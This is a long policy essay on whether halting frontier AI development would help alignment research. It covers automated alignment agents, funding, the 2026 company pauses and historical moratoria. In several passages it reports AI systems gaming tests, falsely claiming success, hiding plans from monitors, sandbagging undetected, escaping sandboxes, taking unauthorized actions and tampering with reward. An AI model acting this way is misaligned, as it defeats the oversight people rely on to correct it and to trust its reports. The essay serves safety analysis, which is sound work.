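Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results. The rules forbade training the small model on a stronger model's answers, so the agents could not copy Claude's good behavior into it.

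The score was the share of the gap between the model's original behavior and perfect behavior that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method for doing poorly on any one of them. Suppose a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third. The ordinary average is 57 percent, but the geometric mean is 40 percent.

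The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to a summary by Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

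The comparison favors the agents because they revised their ideas after every result, while the humans submitted theirs without seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the two results as directly comparable. Anthropic's most striking number should be read with similar care. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin, 20 percent.

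A further 60 runs were a better test of whether agents need human guidance. In half of them, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in the other half they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. However, all the agents had read the same published literature, so they were still building on human work.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. A developer would need a weaker model to align a stronger one in this way if it wanted today's models to align tomorrow's. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 (156 versus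 158 on a general capability index), and the gap was measured only on the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

Earlier work suggests the same. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. This resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it can. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

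That result only partly carried over to other tests. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method there, with a simple scoring system, so the trial's design may explain the lack of improvement. It also warned that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

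### Who writes the tests?

In all of these experiments, people supplied the score that the agents tried to raise. Chen and colleagues make this limit fairly clear in their revised title, which drops "Reliably" from the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and adds "Well-characterized".

Agents are worse at deciding what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked an agent to build benchmarks for AI research assistants. A useful benchmark has to be fair but difficult, so a low score from a strong model is a good sign. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on a benchmark the agent built without human direction. Li and colleagues then asked for a benchmark on whether researchers had answered reviewers' criticisms of their scientific paper. Opus 5 scored 83.1 when the agent was given a one-sentence brief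 by a human, and 65.9 when the agent was given detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources. Direction helped less on a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where the score fell from 90.7 with the brief to 84.4 with the detailed instructions.

Current agents mostly speed up the parts of research for which people have already defined a numerical measure of success. The evidence is limited, because the undirected result comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. Li and colleagues also expect the pattern to change as models improve. If it does, accelerationists will have a fair argument that stronger models would make better alignment researchers, because they could find and define problems as well as solve them.

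### Have researchers exhausted the older models?

The same experiments are evidence against the claim that researchers have little left to learn from older models. Most of the models that the agents improved in August had between two and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny compared with frontier models. All of them were open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them, and two of them, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, date from 2024. They still had large faults that a half-hour of training could reduce. Two teams of 12 agents also spent a week each on larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

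People working at the frontier also suggest that there is plenty left to study. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the April experiment, that they have far more promising research directions than researchers. Amodei's description of current models as a gold mine of insight implies the same. If agents ease the shortage of researchers, the backlog of research directions may shrink quickly, but nobody has shown that it is close to running out.

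Belrose could reply that many remaining faults concern robustness, meaning how well a model resists deliberate manipulation. In 2023 she distinguished robustness from alignment and thought jailbreaks revealed little about a model's goals. Under that distinction, jailbreaks and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads, would not count as alignment faults. Deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way people score its work instead of doing what they want, would still count.

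A stronger reply is that lessons from small models may not apply to dangerous ones. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 supports this, but the results for larger models in the August study count against it. Either way, the concern is a reason to study the most capable existing models, which a halt would leave in place.

### Failures that appear only in stronger models

The claim that new models fail in new ways is the best-supported part of Belrose's argument. The Hugging Face breach required many agents that could plan together and carry out a cyberattack, so nobody could have observed it in GPT-4. Researchers writing for Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, and making that comparison required models that can work in teams. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier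 or were too slight to measure in weaker models. For those failures, an automated researcher has no score to improve.

Stronger models can also be harder to study. Developers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A monitor, usually another AI, can read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

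OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehavior with Astra as with Sol. OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that asked the model to evade, and it found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. These are good reasons not to treat scheming by Astra as proven. But fewer flags are less reassuring when the model has also become better at leaving incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, at least if the monitors depend on reading that reasoning.

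Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

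Stronger models could be more productive researchers, but the case for using them would also weaken if developers could no longer monitor their reasoning, which is the best way to check their honesty. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was crude. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through random variation. In eight cases, though, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its work. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad intentions in its reasoning, but it warns that this may not hold for later models.

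### Can people check the research?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could persuade a developer to release a dangerous model even if the agents doing the research are not secretly sabotaging anything.

Their argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has an answer that experts can verify, such as a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success, and on some fuzzy tasks human judgment is also systematically wrong. Capability research has many crisp tasks, because a developer can train a model, test it and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers need to know whether a powerful model will behave well once it has the opportunity to do serious harm, and nobody can safely test that. They have to measure something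 else and judge how much they can infer from it.

They must also combine many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten experiments suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, that chance is at least 5 percent. Research from many copies of one AI is especially likely to share such assumptions, because the copies have the same training and blind spots.

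Human researchers make errors of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the AI versions to be harder to catch. Training rewards an agent for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that survive are the ones judges tend to miss. Some will also be mistakes no person would make, such as saving a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see what the test is for. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

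Scientists in other fields can recover from bad judgment because later experiments expose it, as happened with the belief in an ether that carried light waves. In alignment, a developer may act on a mistaken safety assessment before any experiment exposes the mistake. The benchmarked problems in the August study largely avoid this difficulty, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but the decision to trust a much more capable system does not.

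This objection would also apply during a halt, since researchers would still use AI agents and still misjudge some of the results. But they would have longer to find the errors before anyone built a stronger model based on those results. Automation makes research faster, but people may then accept conclusions before anyone has had time to refute them.

### When alignment research speeds up capability

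Alignment research can also speed up AI development, which leaves less time for alignment research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly. Researchers developed RLHF partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into products.

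Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had always expected the basic method to run into trouble, because people cannot always evaluate what an AI has done and because deceptive alignment might make it fail. But most researchers then thought that training on human judgments was too expensive to be practical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He thought a working version would let people observe those problems and build more ambitious methods on it.

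He thought the harm was small because safety researchers make up a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and because other companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps "a few days". He also shared Belrose's view that most effective safety work will happen once systems are close enough to dangerous that they show deception and reward hacking.

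A critic in the comments on Christiano's essay thought the harm was much larger. The critic argued that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in AI investment. A defender replied that a convenient, free chat interface mattered more, and that a model trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. The two sides turned out to disagree less than they first thought. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The defender guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic still thought that the money would go disproportionately toward advanced AI, and that there was some chance ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

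All of these figures are guesses. The argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway also weakens Christiano's case, because it reduces the credit for the benefits as much as the blame for the harm. He accepts that most research mainly makes something happen sooner. The question is then whether gaining insight into alignment a few weeks earlier was worth advancing capabilities a few weeks earlier.

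### Don't accelerate the problem

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes this reasoning. It argues that small advances compound, so a slight push early on could make the first lethal system arrive much sooner, and that the pushes would add up if every alignment researcher excused a small one. The essay also compares each new capability to a roll of a die that is weighted more heavily against humanity as models improve, since no theory can predict which capabilities are safe. It adds that because capability research brings money and prestige, people will find plausible excuses for it more easily than they find the flaws in those excuses.

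A commenter found a mistake in the argument about compounding. If capability grows exponentially, a one-time increase brings every later level forward by the same amount of time. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 1 percent. Every later level then arrives about five days sooner, whether the discovery comes one year or ten years before the dangerous system.

The conclusion changes if capability also raises its own growth rate, as it might when AI systems do AI research. Suppose growth is proportional to the square of capability, so that progress becomes explosive after a finite time. A 1 percent increase in capability ten years before that point brings it forward by about 36 days, and the same increase one year before brings it forward by less than four. Another commenter suggested that such a model might justify Conjecture's claim, although the essay gives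 no evidence for the model. Recent signs of recursive self-improvement make the model more plausible than it was in 2023.

The argument about incentives is stronger. A company that sells AI has a motive to believe that alignment research requires its next product. This is a good reason to ask for specific evidence, though the belief may still be true. The evidence should show which failure the company expects to learn about and why it can't learn about it from a model it already has.

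### Speed or access?

The claim that new models show new failures holds up. So does a narrower version of the claim about tools, that recent models are much better than older ones at alignment problems with a clear score. The claim that researchers have nothing left to learn from older models does not hold up.

Current research agents are useful, which is a reason to allow access to them. The August experiments trained small models for half an hour on one chip, and a limit on frontier training runs would not need to forbid that. A future model might do the fuzzier work better, but nobody has shown this yet, and the fall in Astra's monitorability is a reason for doubt.

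New failures give researchers a reason to want new models, but only a weak reason to want them quickly. Suppose a failure first appears in a relatively harmless system, two years before developers reach the level at which it becomes dangerous. If development goes twice as fast, researchers see the failure sooner but have only one year to fix it, so they must work twice as fast to get the same amount done. Belrose's own argument about feedback favors small steps, in which people use well-tested models from one generation to help align the next. Testing takes time, and agents may be unable to speed up the slowest and most important tests. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment take much longer than their half-hour training runs.

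Building more capable models to study their dangers also creates those dangers. In an essay on whether alignment researchers should accept faster AI progress, Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker compare this practice to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to learn how to defend against it. They consider the practice risky even when researchers don't release the model, because the model might escape or leak.

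If a permanent halt worked, researchers would never see the failures of stronger models, but nobody would need to fix them. Losing that experience matters if the halt is temporary or someone evades it, because a developer will then eventually build the stronger model, and researchers will have had less practice with anything like it. Pacing would preserve most of that practice.

Alignment researchers would need adequate access to existing models during a halt. Anyone can download Gemma or Llama, but only Anthropic could have supplied an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 for Sonnet 5 to align. A halt would bring about part of the "winter" that Belrose feared if it left such models available only inside companies or removed the income that pays for the research.

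## What happens to safety research when development stops?

Accelerationists say that a halt removes both the money for alignment research and the motive to do it, but it could remove one without the other. A company with plenty of cash may see no reason to study the safety of a model it is not allowed to build. A company that badly wants to resume development may pay for safety work it would otherwise have put off. A halt's effect on this research therefore depends on who funds it now and what developers must do to get the halt lifted.

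### Who pays for alignment research?

There is no reliable total for spending on alignment research, mainly because AI companies rarely separate it from their other work. They are almost certainly the largest funders, since they own the frontier models and control much of the hardware. ThePrint reports that OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing power this year. If only 1 percent of that went to alignment, it would be $500 million.

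Known funding from outside the companies is much smaller. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in one round of grants in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners started an alignment fund with £15 million the same year. The fund has since grown to about £27 million, partly with money from OpenAI.

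The 1 percent is only an illustration, and companies' promises are a poor guide to the real figure. In 2023 OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of its computing power to research on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the company never delivered that computing power.

Nearly all the companies' funding for safety research depends on frontier models, either through sales or through investors who expect a more valuable model later. Government funding comes from taxes, so a halt would not directly affect it. Philanthropic funding depends partly on AI companies. Open Philanthropy's main donor made his fortune at Facebook, but Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, much of which is in Anthropic shares. A halt that lowered the price of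 those shares would shrink future donations.

However, a ban on training new models would not stop companies from selling the ones they have, and it would save them the cost of the next training run. Anthropic also has large reserves. Its November stock-market flotation raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and 1 percent of that would pay for Open Philanthropy's 2025 round about 20 times over. In the first years of a halt, then, the richest developers could still afford alignment research, but getting them to do it would be harder.

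### Three ways to design a halt

The simplest kind of halt is a ban on training above some limit, with no other provisions. Developers would still have a reason to make their current products reliable, since customers pay for that, but they would gain nothing from learning how to align a stronger model. They would probably move staff to new products, or to getting more out of models just below the limit.

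A reallocation halt also requires developers to move freed-up staff and computing power into safety work. This guarantees some effort but doesn't reward a company if the effort succeeds. A company can meet a quota of people or chips by relabeling ordinary product testing as safety research, so somebody has to check the work itself.

A conditional halt ends for each developer once that developer meets a safety standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly thinks of pacing as a delay of no fixed length.

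The difference in incentives can be large. Suppose a halt leaves a tenth of OpenAI's $50 billion worth of computing power idle, which wastes about $96 million a week. If $200 million of safety research let the company resume four weeks sooner, the research would save it about $385 million in idle computing power. The same research would save it nothing under a bare prohibition or a halt with a fixed end date.

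This calculation assumes that each developer can resume as soon as it passes. If the whole industry can resume once anyone meets the standard, every company has a reason to wait for a rival to pay for the research. Developers are also rewarded for passing the test, which shows that a model is safe only if the test is good. A developer might find it cheaper to lobby for an easier standard, or to train a model just to do well on the test. If the standard is impossible to meet, or nobody believes that regulators will let developers resume as promised, the incentive disappears and the conditional halt works like an unconditional one.

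### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work in 2026. Most of these pauses combined reallocation with a safety condition, and the companies themselves set the condition and judged whether it was met. The table lists these pauses and an earlier freeze at Anthropic. Several involve reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks that developers use to train models.

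| Pause | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
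| Anthropic, July and August | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments, some of them longer | New monitoring and, for some environments, a manual review |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security testing and repairs |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | The company's own judgment that its safeguards are good enough |

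OpenAI's summer pause began on 20 July, when the company shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

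OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company isolated programs that run code written by a model and cut riskier workloads off from the internet. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

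This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Few published figures for a safeguard's overhead are this clear, and the overhead will continue after the pause. A company has a reason to cut back on monitoring if its rivals don't bear the same overhead.

The pause also interrupted safety research. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training. A significant number of training runs and tests involving Astra, then unreleased, had to wait for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems. The company sensibly moved safety and alignment work first, but the interruption shows that an indiscriminate stop can delay the research it is meant to help. A legal halt would need an explicit exemption for safety experiments on existing frontier models.

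By the time the largest run restarted, OpenAI had a new alignment test based on the Hugging Face breach. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left surrounding security systems as bait, to see whether they would attack those instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The pause probably contributed little to Astra's behavior, which OpenAI attributes to several long-running alignment efforts, but it gave the company time to build the test and use it before release.

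During its 11-day September pause in frontier model training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the repairs also protected people outside the company. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

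OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided for itself that it could resume. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organizations, published a review carried out earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A law imposing a conditional halt would presumably require that verification before training resumed.

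### Where Anthropic's engineers went

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the effort from early April, when the company concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. Fortune (2026) gives the same month. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the move alongside the company's response to the summer's incidents, which came months later.

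Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This was a small version of a conditional halt, because managers who wanted their engineers back had a reason to finish the security work. But most of that work was not alignment research. The teams reduced the number of accounts with access to the models' parameters, blocked outgoing network traffic by default and retired old systems. These measures make a dangerous model harder to steal and limit what it can reach, but they do not change its goals.

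The April freeze on training environments was closer to alignment work. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded a model for cheating. It had also accidentally trained on some models' chains of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. While one group rebuilt the system, the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. They found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments then in use. They missed others, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

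In July and August, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. It built a classifier that recognizes attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. It then made a modified version for training, designed to keep models from learning to evade it. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to more isolated environments and gave outside testers new rules, such as confirming that a task is solvable before giving it to a model.

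Anthropic then tested whether bad training environments could explain this kind of behavior. Researchers trained a Claude model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat, and put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on making bioweapons if that satisfied the grading program. None of the company's public models misbehaved as much in the same cybersecurity simulations.

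Anthropic concludes that a lot of cheating during training can make a model willing to do serious harm to complete a task, but does not claim that this was the only cause of the incidents. The experiment is good evidence that useful alignment research doesn't always need a stronger model, since it used an existing class of model and environments the company already had. But outsiders could not easily have done it without those environments. If a halt led developers to close their research departments, such environments would be lost unless someone required the developers to share them.

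The delay Anthropic announced in November moves more capability researchers to safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others are following. They are reviewing training environments and pretraining data and tightening security. UA.News says the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

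Anthropic is also trying a much shorter halt. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making the next one more capable. Security and safety researchers can use the model as soon as Anthropic judges it safe for internal use. This head start partly answers the objection that slowing development keeps better tools from alignment research.

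These cases disprove the claim that halts never lead companies to fund safety research, but they are weaker evidence about a long halt imposed by law. The pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI says its summer pause never covered all research, training or products. Both companies kept selling their existing models and expected to resume. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland, 2026). Nobody has yet seen a company keep hundreds of engineers working on safety for years with no new model to sell.

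Voluntary pauses also depend on standards that a company can change. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than its written policy requires, but a regulator could not rely on that.

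### Two moratoria in biology

Biologists have halted research over safety fears, with very different results. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worried about bacteria carrying new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from viruses that cause tumors. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment.

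One of those precautions was to use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Nobody had a suitable strain, so Roy Curtiss and his team at the University of Alabama spent about a year making one, a version of the gut bacterium E. coli that needed nutrients it would not find in the human body. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved it in 1976. NIH rules required such weakened bacteria for some experiments, so biologists had a use for the new strain. Public research money paid for most of this work.

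A later NIH experiment tested the danger. Researchers in a maximum-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into E. coli and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself. The results appeared in 1979 and helped persuade the NIH to relax its rules. The 1974 moratorium had created demand for a safer bacterium, but it had also covered this kind of experiment, so scientists had to resume the feared research, under strict controls, to find out that the danger was small.

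The second moratorium was closer to a simple ban. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, a type of gain-of-function research. This interrupted about 20 projects, though the NIH later exempted roughly half. The government lifted the halt in December 2017, after adopting a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

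The main research product of those three years was a study of risks and benefits that the NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million to conduct. Gryphon found that records of human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate the absolute probability of an accident. Collecting better records would have been valuable safety research, but the halt came with no large program to do so. The affected scientists also could not end the halt by making their own laboratories safer, because it would last until officials agreed on a policy.

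Both moratoria stopped dangerous experiments for a time, but only the first gave researchers a technical problem to solve so that they could continue. It also helped that those researchers already knew roughly what a safer bacterium would look like. Alignment researchers have no equally clear picture of a safe superintelligence.

### The Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is a better precedent for getting companies to pay. It required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models. No carmaker had a production-ready system that could do this. A company that missed the standard faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car it sold, more than most cars cost at the time.

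The market had not produced the technology by itself, since clean air benefits everyone and a driver gains very little from cleaning their own exhaust. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. Once the standard applied to every manufacturer, a carmaker could no longer save money by leaving the equipment out, and suppliers had a guaranteed market. Corning developed a ceramic honeycomb for catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones, and Engelhard developed catalysts to coat it.

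In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave carmakers an extra year to meet the full limits on these two pollutants, and Congress later granted more time, so the limits took effect only around 1980. But the interim limits were strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Carmakers paid for the research and passed much of the cost on to buyers.

The act let carmakers keep making cars and earning income while they worked on the problem. They risked losing that income only if they failed. This approach resembles pacing with a capability threshold more than an immediate halt. It suggests that a believable threat to stop a company later can lead it to fund safety research without cutting off the revenue it needs to do so.

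The comparison with car emissions standards is weakest on testing. An inspector can measure exhaust directly, and a car that fails does limited harm before somebody repairs it. Even so, in 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. A deceptively aligned AI might do the same without being instructed to by its developer. A strict AI standard would create demand for models that pass, but whether those models were safe would depend on how hard the tests were to cheat.

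### Would politics and defection spoil the research?

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, questions whether research could achieve much during a halt. Its author had supported a pause but became less enthusiastic after talking to antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. Antra agrees that AI is developing too fast, but calls the idea of doing the science during a pause "a pipe dream".

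Antra argues that a halt would reward cheating. A powerful AI is useful even if its owner keeps it secret, while a nuclear weapon has little everyday use and deters others only if they know about it. Few people outside the frontier companies now look for cheap ways to train a powerful AI, because they expect the leaders to build one first with enormous data centers. If a halt stopped the leaders, cheaper methods would become much more attractive to everyone else. Antra doubts that a ban on training could hold for more than three or four years.

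Once development stopped, lobbyists would write their own interests into the rules of the halt, and politicians would find it almost impossible to let development resume, whatever the research showed. Developers could predict this, and if they saw only a 10 percent chance of being allowed to resume after meeting the standard, their expected reward for the research would be a tenth of what it would be if permission were certain. A conditional halt would then lose most of its advantage over a ban with no conditions for ending it.

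Several commenters disagreed. One replied that researchers could still run experiments during a halt. They could develop a method on a weaker model and test it on stronger ones, up to the limit the treaty allows, with no pressure to release the next product. The same commenter argued that nobody can hide a data center that uses several gigawatts of power. Antra answered that research on more efficient methods needs only a few billion dollars and many megawatts, rather than gigawatts, so it is easier to hide. Another commenter thought companies already pursue efficiency wherever it is profitable, and that inspectors could track more chips as the methods improved.

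Antra also asked how a discovery made during a halt would reach the people who need it, who would pay for further work, and how the results would change the treaty's limits. None of the replies fully answered these questions. Someone secretly breaking a treaty has no duty to use its safety methods, so those methods must be cheap and convincing enough for a cheater to want them. The weakened E. coli strain was simple to get to its users because the NIH funded much of the research and could make its use a condition of grants. An AI treaty would need a comparable body, with its own budget, to choose the methods and require their use.

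The commenter who defended experiments thought the whole question depended on whether alignment methods that work on one model also work on the next. If they do, a halt gives researchers more time to find good ones, but otherwise the commenter expected disaster with or without a halt. The commenter did not know whether two to five years of work on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could have produced a technique that prevented the Hugging Face breach. The experiments by Chen and colleagues give some reason for hope because their agents' methods carried over to larger models, though only for failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

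## Would a halt pass the lead to less careful developers?

A halt can add danger by passing the lead to a rival, but only if the rival keeps developing AI while others stop, overtakes them before the halt has achieved its purpose, and is less careful than they are. People who make this argument usually have China in mind. The rival could also be a company in the same country that ignores a voluntary pause, or a secret project that evades a compulsory one.

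### Rivals at home

A company that pauses alone loses ground first to nearby competitors, which can buy the same chips and hire the same people. Anthropic used this argument when it weakened its pause pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

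The reasoning makes sense for one company. If a less careful rival will finish an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause delays the danger by only a month, and the careful company loses its influence. But every company near the front can say the same about the others, so this is the prisoner's dilemma again. The promise is also weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic did postpone its next big training run in November, but it was ahead at about that time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the highest-scoring public model on a widely used index. The delay therefore fits the new policy but does not show that Anthropic would pause if it were behind.

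A law that halts every developer in a country mostly prevents less careful developers from taking the lead, because no domestic competitor can gain by continuing. The research might still move abroad.

### When stem-cell research met a limit

US stem cell policy offers some evidence on how much research moves when a government restricts it. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Private and state funders could still pay for work on new lines, so the restriction was much weaker than a halt.

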